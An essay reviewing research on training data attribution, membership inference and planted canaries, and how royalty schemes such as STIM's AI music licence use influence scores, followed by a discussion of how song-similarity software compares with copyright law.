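Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, suggest that part of the problem is scaling. In their benchmark, methods that rescaled gradients to equal length generally beat methods that didn't, though the same step promoted the Buenos Aires fragment. They also found that earlier fact-tracing tests had favoured word matching, because the supporting documents shared so many words with the question. To fix this, they trained models on text with the names swapped, for example Google in place of Microsoft. On an 8-billion-parameter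 model, gradient similarity then placed 63% of the relevant documents in its top 50, against 31% for BM25. Representation similarity, which is simpler, also reached 63%.

In another test, the same researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Several attribution methods did reasonably well until the team added safe examples written in a similar style, such as refusals of harmful requests. On the 8-billion-parameter model, representation similarity fell from 0.99 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, and LESS, a gradient method, fell from 0.63 to 0.37. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to judge whether text is harmful, barely changed. The attribution methods had given high scores to examples that were similar in style but not in content. In music, the same error could lead to crediting a recording because it sounds like the one that influenced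 the output.

Attribution was still useful in practice in these tests. When Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retrained, the new model was safer. But no method was best on every task, and a simple classifier that needs little compute sometimes selected training data better than a compute-intensive influence score.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to reduce the effect of surface features by changing the query. An ordinary influence function estimates which training examples support one particular output, including its incidental details. The concept-based version replaces the output with a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a trait, such as "evil", and estimates which examples strengthen it. For an answer that recommended violent revenge but also mentioned identity checks and free speech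 law, ordinary influence functions returned training data about legal terms and tax relief, while the concept-based version returned material on oppression, criminality and conspiracy theories.

Researchers tested the scores by retraining models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmless and half material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait being traced, and training on only the top 10–20% often made it stronger than training on everything. Ordinary influence functions also worked, but the concept version did better across the datasets. A much faster method, which measures how strongly each example activates the trait, was competitive when the training and test topics were close but sometimes failed when they were not.

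On real conversation data, a model trained on the 5% of examples picked by the shortcut followed instructions as well as one trained on the whole set, and it scored 0.8 instead of 2.3 out of 100 for "evil". This is encouraging for developers who want to control what a model learns, but less useful to an individual creator. A concept such as "fingerpicked folk guitar" might identify recordings that taught the model a style, but it would not separate one guitarist's influence from that of others who play in the same style.

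### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank training data differently for the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fall into four families, which use gradients, the model's internal activations, separate programs that measure similarity of meaning, or word overlap.

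Methods from different families agreed poorly. Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning. A second test used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it passed 65% only for word overlap paired with similarity of meaning. Scores from influence functions and plain gradient similarity did predict each other's rankings of pairs, but their full rankings barely correlated. The pattern was broadly stable across models and datasets, so it probably isn't specific to one experiment.

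We can't tell from low agreement which method is wrong. The methods may measure different things, and Schoenegger and Roth did not compare the rankings with retraining. They warn that when methods disagree, a party acting in bad faith could choose whichever one supports its claim, even after others had given negative results.

Suppose four independent methods each have a 5% chance of ranking an irrelevant work high enough to support a claim. A claimant who tries all four and reports only the best result has a 19% chance of finding such support, since 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19. The reported method's own error rate would still be 5%. Anyone judging the claim would need to know how many methods the claimant tried, or to have chosen the method beforehand.

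### Testing whether a work was in the training set

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what was in the training data. The guitarist doesn't, and she can't find out from an influence score. The formula needs only the model and a recording, so it will produce a score even for a recording that the developer never had. That score would estimate how adding the recording to the training data might change the model.

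Membership inference is a separate test of whether a particular item was in the training set. Models tend to predict their training text better than similar text they weren't trained on, so the simplest version flags an item when the model's loss on it is unusually low.

Early evaluations of membership inference tests reported average accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a test can do well on average without confidently identifying any training item. They proposed counting how many training items a test catches while wrongly flagging at most one in a thousand items that weren't in the training data. Most earlier tests did badly by this measure, and the new test they introduced was ten times as powerful at low false positive rates.

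Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests also often flag items that merely resemble something in the training set. In their example, an auditor tells a judge that a company trained on sensitive data, and the company responds by showing how often the test is wrong about similar items. A test could likewise wrongly flag a songwriter's independent work if it resembles a training song.

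Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, go further and argue that no ordinary membership test, however good, can prove that a commercial model trained on a given work. Such proof requires knowing the test's false positive rate, which is the share of models trained without the work that the test would flag anyway. Measuring that rate would require training many models that match the accused model in everything except that work. Researchers can do this with small models in a laboratory, but outsiders can't do it with a commercial model because they don't know its data or training procedure.

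Running the test instead on other works that the model can't have seen, and counting the false alarms, can give the wrong false positive rate for the work in question. Suppose the test concerns a poem, and that half of all models trained without it would predict it well, while none would predict any of 1,000 comparison poems well. The comparison would suggest a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate for this poem is 50%. There is only one commercial model to examine, so nobody can tell whether it is among the half that would predict the poem well without training on it.

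The comparison works also have to resemble the disputed one, which is hard to arrange. News articles published after the model's training data ends are certainly new to it, but they mention new events and people, which alone may make them harder to predict. Using articles from just before and just after the cutoff reduces this difference but limits the test to a narrow period. Developers may also have collected a given source much earlier than the official cutoff, or added data later.

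Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts doesn't fully solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the books could equally well have been about Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and other freely licensed pages, but not on the novels, will still predict the text with "Harry Potter" better than the text with "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles use the published name. A fair comparison would need a world in which Rowling had published the other name and everyone had written about that instead.

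### Markers planted in advance

The calculation becomes possible if the publisher adds a random marker, called a canary, to the work before releasing it. For example, a newspaper could put a random nine-digit number in the hidden code of each article. It could later measure the model's loss on the number it used and on many others it could have used, and see where the real one ranks.

Let X be the set of possible markers, and let the newspaper flag the model only if the real marker ranks among the k with the lowest loss. If the model never trained on the marker, then:

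false positive rate ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers. This holds because, for any given model, at most k markers can occupy the top k places. The newspaper drew its marker at random, without any connection to the model, so the chance that it drew one of those is at most k in |X|. It doesn't matter how strange the model is or what else was in its training data. With 1,000 possible markers, a first-place ranking has at most a 0.1% chance of happening by luck.

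The guarantee holds only if the marker is random and nobody repeats it elsewhere for other reasons. A meaningless string in the page code is much less likely to be repeated than a character's name. The newspaper must also account for the number of tests it runs. If it checks 10,000 articles and flags every marker in the top 1%, it should expect about 100 flags even if the model trained on none of them.

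*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* is a recent system of this kind.

The 2026 paper on it reports 36,000 simulated trials, with the false positive rate held at 1%. In one setting, where 10% of the data contained markers and the simulated model had 7 billion parameters, a positive result was 73 times as likely if the model had trained on the data as if it had not. The odds that a model trained on the data also depend on the other evidence. If that evidence put the odds at 1 to 10, a positive result would raise them to 7.3 to 1, a probability of about 88%. The designers have not yet tested the system on real language models or extended it to services that return only generated text.

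*Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) takes a related approach, in which the owner puts a statistical signal into the wording of a whole dataset. Detection requires only ordinary access to the model, and the method has a proven limit on its false positive rate. In experiments on four models and three datasets, the signal survived light editing and was still detectable when the developer had used only part of the data. However, the experiments tested fine-tuning, where a dataset makes up a much larger share of the training data than one publisher's articles would in a model's main training run.

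Planted markers can't help with work already in circulation without them. A developer that cleans hidden code out of web pages would also remove any marker hidden in that code, perhaps without noticing. A positive result shows that the model trained on a marked copy, not that the copy shaped any particular output.

For unmarked work, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, which is getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt that doesn't contain it. This works only if the model has memorised the passage. Otherwise a creator depends on the developer's disclosure or on a legal presumption that the developer used her work. A summary is much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but a model could learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

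## Royalties calculated from influence scores

A licence can spare a musician from having to prove that a company trained on her work, because the company and the rights holders agree on the training data beforehand. In September 2025 STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for more than 100,000 songwriters, composers and publishers, launched such a licence for AI music services. Every licensee must use an outside attribution provider, according to *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of such societies. STIM's preferred provider is the start-up Sureel. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm company whose users make covers and AI-generated songs.

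### From a registered song to a payment

According to *Generating Music, Paying Musicians*, STIM members first register their works with Sureel, which by default forbids AI developers to train on them, and then opt in if they want to license them. Few members can opt in yet. STIM's *What should I do if I want my music to be included* limits the licence to rights holders whom the society has consulted individually and who control both the composition and the recording. A songwriter who opts in later will need permission from every co-author and from whoever owns the recording.

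The developer then trains its model under a licence that covers one version, so a retrained model requires a new licence. Sureel's software has to run during training, when it learns a set of numbers that its patent calls "static attribution vectors". These help it calculate what percentage of an output to attribute to each training example. The technology is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily judge how close the percentages come to a leave-one-out effect. The software also can't score a model trained without it, so the licence didn't help musicians seeking money from the generators that Suno and Udio had already built.

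Once people start generating songs, STIM's *License for AI services* requires the developer to report which recordings and compositions influenced the results, and to what extent. At first STIM wants these analyses every month so that it can evaluate the technology, which it calls "relatively new and untested".

STIM splits payments for training equally among all the works in the licence. It divides payments for generated music according to the attribution results or, if those are unreliable, according to how the service used the works in training. In its explanation, STIM doesn't say how it will decide that a result is unreliable, and it gives no formula for converting influence into money.

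The formula that converts influence scores into royalties can affect payments as much as the scores themselves. Suppose a generated song earns one dollar for rights holders, and four recordings have influence scores of 6, 3, 1 and −2. Here are two simple ways to divide the dollar.

| Recording | Score | In proportion to positive scores | Equal pay for the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | $0.60 | $0.50 |
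| B | 3 | $0.30 | $0.50 |
| C | 1 | $0.10 | $0 |
| D | −2 | $0 | $0 |

Both rules pay out the whole dollar even when no recording had much influence. If every score were a hundred times smaller, the payments would be the same, so A's owner cannot tell from a 60-cent payment whether A had much influence.

The licensee pays STIM through a mix of licence fees and revenue shares, according to Simon Gozzi, the society's head of business development, who is quoted in *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company* (Desmarais, 2025). Shortly after the launch, there were no examples of actual payments to report. Some of Songfox's payments should be easy to work out, since a user who makes a cover has chosen the song, and its writer can be identified without an influence score.

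### Recordings that score high for every output

Earlier studies of influence scores found that a few training examples rank near the top for almost every output. If a service paid on raw scores, the owners of those recordings would collect part of almost every royalty.

In *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects music models. They put the scores on a common scale and split each one into three parts. The global part is a recording's average score across all outputs. The group part is how much the recording's average for a cluster of related outputs differs from the global part. The rest is specific to one output.

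Suppose a recording scores 4 and 2 for two outputs in one cluster, and 1 for each of two outputs in another. Its global part is 2, the average of all four scores. Its average in the first cluster is 3, so the group part there is 1. That leaves 1 of the 4 points as specific to the first output. Someone who paid royalties on all 4 points would mostly be paying for influence that the recording also had on other outputs.

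The team fine-tuned four music models, the largest with 3.3 billion parameters, on 30,000 ten-second clips and generated 480 outputs. The table shows the share of score variation that came from the global and group parts, as a range across the four models.

| Method | Global part | Group part |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 14–65% | 13–24% |
| Gradient similarity | 11–40% | 11–21% |
| LoGra | 6–13% | 7–10% |
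| TRAK | 2–4% | 3–5% |
| Expected by chance | 0.2% | 2% |

High global scores partly reflect real influence. When Han and colleagues retrained the model without the 3,000 clips with the highest global scores, it became less likely to produce its earlier outputs than when they retrained it without 3,000 random clips. The owners of such recordings have a reasonable claim to be paid, but arguably from the money for training, since their work supports the whole model. Under STIM's rules, they would get an equal share of that money and could then be paid again for each generated song.

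The clusters didn't correspond to genres either. Two outputs from the same cluster came from prompts in the same genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. A society that wanted to pay "folk" musicians for folk-like outputs could not use the scores to identify those outputs.

### The case for paying this way

Creators' organisations have a strong argument that the present situation is worse. STIM's *Why should I, as a songwriter, allow my works to be included* points out that many AI services use protected music without permission or payment and produce music that competes with it. CISAC projects that AI could take up to 24% of music creators' revenue by 2028. Unlike a one-off fee, a share of revenue would grow if a service became very popular. Collective licensing also gives songwriters with little bargaining power the same terms as others in the scheme.

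The law firm Venable (2026) argues that attribution for payment may never be certain and only has to be "fit-for-purpose". This seems right, though incomplete. Nobody can divide the money perfectly, and an equal split is also flawed because a song the model barely used earns as much as one it relied on heavily.

Influence scores can be rougher if their errors cancel out. If a method overpays a songwriter for one output and underpays her for the next, her yearly total may be about right, at least if her work influences many outputs. But if the method gives certain recordings a share of the royalties for every output, or always misses her style of playing, more outputs won't correct the error.

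Canada's society, SOCAN, is at an earlier stage. In July 2026, SOCAN (2026) announced a collaboration with Musical AI, a Canadian attribution company, based on the principles that musicians should opt in to AI uses and should receive credit and pay when their work influences an output. Musical AI assesses recordings and compositions separately, which is useful because a label often owns the recording while a songwriter or publisher owns the song.

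SOCAN Magazine's *SOCAN is exploring new technology to protect music creators* describes SOCAN's attribution project as a test of whether attribution is accurate and reliable enough to support payment. SOCAN has not committed to making payments based on the results. In the pilot, Musical AI will analyse a selection of publicly available AI-generated songs. It has no access to the models that produced them, so it can only compare the songs with existing music.

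### When a claimant owns the measuring tool

On 10 June 2026 Warner Music Group, one of the three largest record companies, announced an agreement to buy Sureel. Warner promised that Sureel would keep operating as a standalone platform for the rest of the industry, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. STIM had promised "neutral, third-party attribution technology" when it launched its licence nine months earlier.

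Warner also earns money from AI music. It licensed its catalogue to Suno in November 2025 and has a deal with Udio. According to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026), Suno trained its v6 models on licensed Warner music and its own users' data. Warner therefore claims a share of the revenue of AI music services and is also the prospective owner of a company that calculates who should get such revenue.

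There is no public evidence that Warner has influenced a Sureel score, but it could benefit without falsifying one. Any attribution company has to decide how much weight to give recordings that affect every output, how many recordings should share a payment, and when a score is too small to count. Each choice can be defensible and still favour large catalogues over small ones. When the pool of money is fixed, a higher share for Warner's recordings reduces someone else's, and those who lose out can check little if the method is proprietary. One advantage of ownership by a claimant is that a record company wants its tool to detect unlicensed use, while an AI developer might prefer that it didn't.

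In July 2026 two organisations of independent publishers, IMPEL and IMPF, announced a trial of Sureel on selected songs in a closed environment. Sureel's founder, Tamay Aykut, told Music Week that the company's role was to provide a "neutral, trusted calculation layer". The trial can show publishers whether the results look sensible for their own songs, but checking whether the tool treats their songs and Warner's alike would require a test that includes both.

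Sony has a similar double interest. It owns Sony Music, another of the three largest record companies, and its research division, Sony AI, has developed an attribution method based on machine unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it forgets something. *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning* (Choi, Koo and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a text-to-music model that Sony AI had trained on 115,000 tracks.

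Sony's researchers make the model forget a generated song and then check which training tracks the change affects most. One round of unlearning produces a score for every track, whereas making the model forget each training track in turn and checking how the generated song changes would take 115,000 rounds. A possible reason this can work is that the influence formula gives the same answer when the generated song and the training track are swapped, if the quantity of interest is the model's loss on the generated song.

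Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Group’s blueprint for AI music detection tech is promising* reports that, in tests, the method always correctly identified a track known to be in the training data, and the model's overall quality did not suffer. The method also concentrated influence on fewer tracks than a similarity-based method did. These results are encouraging, but identifying one known track is much easier than dividing credit for a new song among thousands of recordings, and a method can concentrate its scores on the wrong tracks.

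The other checks Choi and colleagues list in their abstract are a search for good settings and a measure of consistency. Basing royalties on the scores would require comparing them with a model retrained without the top-ranked tracks, which none of the listed checks does. Complete Music Update (2026) called the gap between a Nikkei headline about the technology and the paper's findings "fairly big". Sony has not announced a product.

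### How a developer could lower its bill

Even an impartial auditor would have to score whatever model the developer chose to build. *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could use that choice to pay authors less while still benefiting from their work.

A developer can manipulate influence scores because a text the model already predicts well has a small training gradient. Extra training on an author's book therefore tends to lower the book's score, while unlearning a text makes the model worse at predicting it and tends to raise its score. If an author's book and a free book start with equal scores and gradients of equal size, a developer who halves the first gradient and doubles the second makes the free book's score four times the author's, assuming the gradients keep their directions.

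Keating and colleagues trained a model with about 11 million parameters on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain works. They treated 15 books as works whose authors were owed money and five as free, and repeated the experiment with five different divisions of the books. At each of 1,000 points in the generated text, they split the payment equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest scores. Without seeing the scores, the developer fine-tuned the model on the books whose authors were owed money and, in some versions, made it unlearn the free ones.

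| Change after training | Authors' share of $1, TRAK | Authors' share of $1, LoGra | Accuracy on the authors' books |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.72 | $0.72 | 68.1% |
| Fine-tuning | $0.65 | $0.67 | 60.5% |
| Fine-tuning and mild unlearning | $0.47 | $0.61 | 58.0% |
| Fine-tuning and stronger unlearning | $0.26 | $0.60 | 48.4% |

Accuracy here means how often the model correctly predicted the next character in passages it had not trained on. The worst-hit author's share under TRAK fell from 13 cents to about one cent with the stronger unlearning. The researchers also asked GPT-4o which of the 20 books each generated passage sounded like. It chose the right book 67% of the time before the changes and 79–82% of the time afterwards, so the model had become better at imitating the authors even though their royalties had fallen.

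The loss of accuracy seriously limits the result, because few companies would accept a fall from 68% to 48% to save on royalties. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning made the model fit its training books too closely. A passage can also sound like *Dracula* without being very useful. The milder version is more worrying, since it took 25 cents from the authors under TRAK while lowering accuracy by 10 percentage points. It is unclear how much a real developer could save this way, because production models are far larger and the experiment did not include Sureel's or Musical AI's methods.

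A developer also probably couldn't pass off the whole procedure as routine. Companies have good reason to fine-tune on valuable licensed work, but deliberately making a model worse at public-domain books is harder to explain. Fine-tuning alone, which would arouse no suspicion, reduced the authors' royalties by only five to seven cents.

Rights holders can manipulate scores too. Keating and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which data providers raised their pay by supplying examples that the model predicted badly. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting where participants keep their data private and send only model updates to a central server. One participant raised its measured contribution, without harming the model's accuracy, by adding a few synthetic examples from categories missing in its own data.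 Songwriters send recordings instead of updates, so the attack would not carry over directly. But a large catalogue owner who knew what a scoring method rewarded could register the works most likely to score well.

### Noisy scores and fixed fees

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *What's a Credit Worth?*, treat inaccurate scores as a problem of contract design. Their contracts combine a fixed fee with a royalty that depends on the attribution score of a creator's whole catalogue. The more noise there is in the score, the more a royalty exposes the creator to chance. They recommend this rate:

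royalty rate = informativeness / risk aversion, limited to between 0 and 1

Informativeness is the slope of the line that best predicts a catalogue's true contribution from its score. It is normally 1 if scores are perfect and 0 if they carry no information. Risk aversion measures how strongly the creator prefers a steady income. The formula comes from weighing the benefit of tying payments to contributions, which grows in proportion to the royalty rate, against the harm of unpredictable income, which grows with the square of the rate.

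To measure informativeness, the researchers fine-tuned an audio model on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. They compared the true effects of leaving out each catalogue with estimates from EK-FAC and a variant of TRAK. Under either method, at most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee. The median catalogue's signal was about 0.05 times as strong as the noise, which makes its informativeness 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. With a risk aversion of 2, its royalty rate would be about 2.4%. In a second experiment, with 100 artists and a model that generates music as notes, no artist had scores precise enough for a royalty to beat a fixed fee.

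The two audio methods were about equally good at ranking, but their scores differed in size by a factor of roughly a thousand. If a collecting society divided a fixed pool in proportion to the scores, any factor common to all artists would cancel out, but errors that vary between artists would remain. For six of the 22 artists, higher EK-FAC scores went with smaller true contributions.

The formula also depends on somebody wanting pay to follow contribution. In this model, a platform that cared only about profit would always choose a fixed fee, because creators demand extra money for accepting an uncertain income. The case for royalties therefore rests on fairness or on pressure from regulators and creators, and with present scores it is weak for most artists. It may be weaker still for large models, since MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) reports that removing one work from a big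 training set often leaves a generated image unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the people paid from influence scores should not calculate them. A creator who controlled the scores could make them less variable without changing their average, and would gain because the income looked steadier. They prove that no contract made up of a fixed fee and a royalty can deter this. They count record labels as creators, so the same problem would arise if a label controlled its own attribution tool. They suggest that the platform do the scoring, but the experiment with the 20 books shows that platforms also have a motive to cheat. That makes Zhang and colleagues' other suggestion, an outside auditor or collecting society, more attractive.

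### Payment and displacement

Fair payment might not protect creators' sales. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform, similar to a stock photography site, that sells two creators' work alongside AI-generated content trained on it. If a creator leaves, the platform loses her training data.

Suppose the less popular creator needs $10 a month to cover her costs. If the platform pays nothing for training, she must earn the $10 from sales, so the platform keeps the price of creators' work low enough for her to find buyers. Now suppose the platform must split half of its AI revenue equally between the two creators. If that revenue is $40, each creator gets $10, and she stays even if she sells nothing. The platform can then raise the price of creators' work and steer customers to the AI version. In the model, she loses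 all her sales and only supplies training data. Both creators end up with more money than before, but consumers are worse off.

This result depends on one company controlling both prices, which fits a stock photography site better than Songfox. It also splits revenue equally rather than by influence scores. When Luo and colleagues weighted payments by how much each creator's work improved the AI, money shifted towards the better creator, and in some cases the other no longer earned enough to stay. More precise attribution could therefore hurt the people whose work contributes least. STIM tries to limit displacement by requiring licensees to ensure that generated music doesn't erode royalties for conventional music.

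### Independent works

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of anyone using an influence score to charge or block an independent work. The schemes are young, and STIM's licence covers only music from services that have signed it. If Sureel credits the wrong songwriter for a Songfox output, one participant gets money that another should have had, but someone who wrote a folk ballad at home isn't part of the calculation.

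A songwriter who wrote a ballad without AI could face royalty claims if a collecting society or label ran an attribution tool on songs of unknown origin. The tool would rank training recordings for her ballad just as it does for a generated song, and someone could conclude that she owes the artists at the top of the ranking. She would then have to show that she had not used an AI model. Even if she had used one, a high influence score would not prove that her song copied anything.

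## Similarity, copying and independent creation

A collecting society checking whether a ballad of unknown origin draws on older songs usually has only the audio, so it has to compare the ballad with existing music. According to Complete Music Update, the attribution technology Sony is developing would also compare music with existing songs when an AI company refuses to cooperate.

### How software compares songs

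An exact fingerprint identifies a specific recording. For music, software can compute it from the loudest frequencies at each moment, a pattern that usually survives a change of volume or file format. A match is therefore good evidence that two files contain the same recording. A new performance of the same song has a different fingerprint, so this method does not detect cover versions.

Melody comparison can catch the cover because it compares notes. One method, Percent Melodic Identity, uses a technique from genetics for aligning molecular sequences. It moves both tunes into the same key, treats every note as equally long, aligns the two sequences and counts the notes that match. C–D–E–G–E and C–D–E–A–E match on four notes out of five and score 80%. Two tunes with the same notes score 100% even if their rhythms are completely different. In *Are computers really better at judging copyright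 infringement cases than humans?* (2023), Brian McBrearty, a forensic musicologist who testifies in copyright disputes, objects to this loss of rhythm and adds that the same note can have a different musical function over a different chord.

Another algorithm compares the steps between successive notes and weights them against a database of 14,063 pop songs. In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*, Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) report that it agreed with the courts in 18 of 20 earlier disputes over melody, compared with 16 for Percent Melodic Identity. Comparing melodies with ordinary pop is a sensible refinement because two songwriters can easily arrive at a common run of notes independently.

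Learned embeddings are the most flexible method and the hardest to interpret. A neural network turns each recording into a list of numbers, called a vector, and places recordings it treats as alike close together. Software often compares two vectors, a and b, by the angle between them:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose the list had only two numbers, one for the instruments and production and one for the tune. The ballad is (4, 1) and a guitarist's recording is (4, −1). Their tune numbers are opposite, but their similarity is (16 − 1)/17, or 0.88 out of 1, because the two recordings share a strong instrumental sound. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and few have such a clear meaning, so nobody can simply delete the ones that represent style. Han and colleagues found that the musical aspect an embedding picks up depends on which network produced it.

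It is also unclear how high a similarity score must be to count as evidence of copying. In *Technological Aspects of Generative AI in the Context of Copyright*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Axel Brando (2025) explains that in spaces with very many dimensions, most points are about the same distance from one another, and concludes that the usual similarity measures can't provide a reliable threshold for originality. The threshold may also need to differ between kinds of music. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a study which found that non-Western genres make up only a small fraction of the hours in music datasets, and that models perform unevenly across genres as a result. An embedding network trained on datasets like these might place most songs from an unfamiliar tradition close together and so produce false matches among them.

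Sony's CLEWS is an embedding method designed to recognise the same composition in different recordings, instead of the same general sound. Its training data identify which tracks are versions of the same song, but not which passages correspond. *Supervised contrastive learning from weakly-labeled audio segments for musical version matching* (2025) describes how CLEWS divides tracks into short segments and learns from partial matches between them. This should help it find one borrowed chorus in an otherwise new song.

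CLEWS outperformed every system the researchers compared it with, many by a large margin. It remained accurate at every segment length they tried except five seconds, at which they sometimes couldn't tell by ear whether two segments were versions of the same song. Courts do have to deal with passages that short. The disputed passages in the 40 cases that Yuan and colleagues collected averaged 25 seconds, but the shortest lasted three.

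Even a perfect version matcher would not detect copying. It should match two singers' recordings of the folk song "Darling Corey" even if neither singer had ever heard the other.

### What a court asks

In the United States, a claimant has to prove that the defendant copied the earlier work and took enough protected expression to make the two works, or parts of them, substantially similar. There are rarely witnesses to copying, so claimants usually rely on evidence of access (a reasonable opportunity to hear the earlier song) and on similarities that copying would explain. Similarity is therefore used both as evidence of copying and as a measure of how much protected material the defendant took. A matching score might help prove copying but be useless for judging the amount of protected material taken.

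Much of what makes songs sound alike is not protected by copyright. Yuan and colleagues list scales, certain rhythmic patterns and timbres as too basic for copyright, and point out that many blues songs use the same scale and 12-bar chord progression. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (2024) describes how courts filter out the unprotected material and then compare what is left. A claimant has to show more similarity when the earlier work is less original.

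Suppose the folk ballad and the 1990s chorus from earlier both use the chords C, G, A minor and F, one of the most common progressions in pop, at the same tempo, and their melodies match on 45% of notes. A simple program that averages the scores for chords, tempo and melody would rate the songs 82% similar.

| Aspect | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Chords | 100% | Excluded |
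| Tempo | 100% | Excluded |
| Melody | 45% | 45% |
| Average | 82% | 45% |

Filtering out the chords and tempo leaves only the melody, and a 45% match there is weaker evidence of copying than it looks. Yuan and colleagues found the same figure for the main disputed phrase in the "Blurred Lines" case, where a jury decided that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". They described it as comparable to chance for random melodies composed from the same scales. McBrearty thinks this only makes sense under a very narrow definition of "same". Still, the chance level for our two songs could well be higher, because they share their chords and melodies tend to settle on chord notes.

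The program also ignores access, so the ballad would get the same score whether or not its writer had ever heard the 1990s song.

A low score can also mislead. Copying a short phrase may infringe if the phrase is important enough, yet it would barely change the average for a whole song. Style causes a different problem. Music Business Worldwide's *What does an attribution engine actually do?* notes that an AI output can capture a singer's delivery so well that listeners recognise her, even if the song resembles nothing she has recorded. An embedding might give that output a very high score, though it copies none of her melodies or lyrics.

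### Coincidence in court

In *Selle v. Gibb*, Ronald Selle, a Chicago-area musician, accused the Bee Gees of copying his song "Let It End" in "How Deep Is Your Love". His expert testified that the songs were too alike for anyone to have written them independently, and the jury found for Selle. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1984. Selle had performed his song two or three times and mailed it to eleven companies, but he had no evidence that it had ever reached the Bee Gees. Yuan and colleagues call it "extravagantly unlikely" that the Bee Gees knew the song. Andrew Lloyd Webber avoided liability on similar grounds in *Repp v. Webber*, which also involved very similar melodies.

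The Bee Gees also had a tape of themselves working on the song, the sort of evidence an amateur songwriter may never think to keep. Her honest belief that she made up the tune would not be enough by itself. George Harrison lost the case over "My Sweet Lord" because the judge found he had subconsciously copied "He's So Fine", which he had heard.

Automated matching is likely to find many more coincidences like Selle's, because software can compare a new song with everything in a database. If two unrelated songs had a one-in-a-million chance of being as alike as Selle's and the Bee Gees', a search of 100 million recordings would still find about 100 coincidental matches for each new song. An expert who looked only at the best match could easily conclude that coincidence was impossible.

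### Listeners, algorithms and 40 verdicts

Yuan and colleagues asked 51 people to judge the songs in 40 cases that courts in seven jurisdictions decided between 1915 and 2018. Participants heard the full recordings, heard only the melodies, or read only the lyrics. They rated how similar the two works in each case were and decided whether one infringed the other. The researchers compared these answers and the results of similarity algorithms with the courts' decisions.

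Listeners who heard full recordings reached at most 83% accuracy, and the algorithms at most 75%. With 40 cases, that gap is about three verdicts, too few to establish that listeners are better. People who saw only the lyrics did no better than chance. The courts found no infringement in 22 of the 40 cases, so a program that always answered "no infringement" would have scored 55%.

Individual listeners barely beat that. According to McBrearty, they agreed with the court's decision 57.9% of the time with full recordings, 57.5% with melodies and 51.5% with lyrics. The 83% figure is a maximum, and probably depends on combining many people's ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about relying on one moderator's listening to check a match.

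An earlier experiment by Jamie Lund helps explain why people find the task hard. When she changed features such as tempo, key and orchestration but kept the melodies from two real cases the same, listeners' judgements about infringement changed. People, like embeddings, respond to the overall sound even when the question is about the tune. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, hearing only the melody did not bring listeners' judgements closer to the courts' decisions, although the researchers had expected it to.

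The study also treats court decisions as correct, although courts make mistakes. McBrearty considers the "Blurred Lines" verdict wrong and would give credit to any person or algorithm that disagreed with it. More importantly for independent creators, the researchers left out cases that depended on whether the shared material was protectable, such as when both songs resembled a work in the public domain. The 75% therefore doesn't measure how well software handles stock material. Even without those cases, the best algorithm disagreed with the court about one time in four. Yuan and colleagues conclude that algorithms may supplement human judgement but are unlikely to replace it, which seems right.

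### Paying for influence

Royalty schemes based on influence scores use contracts to avoid the court's test. McBrearty (2026), in *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance*, argues that these schemes end up charging for what copyright deliberately leaves free. A track might get a 4% influence score for Billy Joel because of its piano sound, chords and general style, without infringing any copyright. He compares this to making an omelette, which a Jacques Pépin recipe may influence without him owing Pépin anything.

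McBrearty also warns people who use AI music against treating a clean score as permission. An advertising agency could pay all the attribution fees on a track and still lose a lawsuit if the track copies a protected melody from someone outside the scheme, because the fee agreement binds only the companies that joined it. McBrearty sells pre-release checks for this kind of copying, so he has an interest in the warning, but the legal point is sound.

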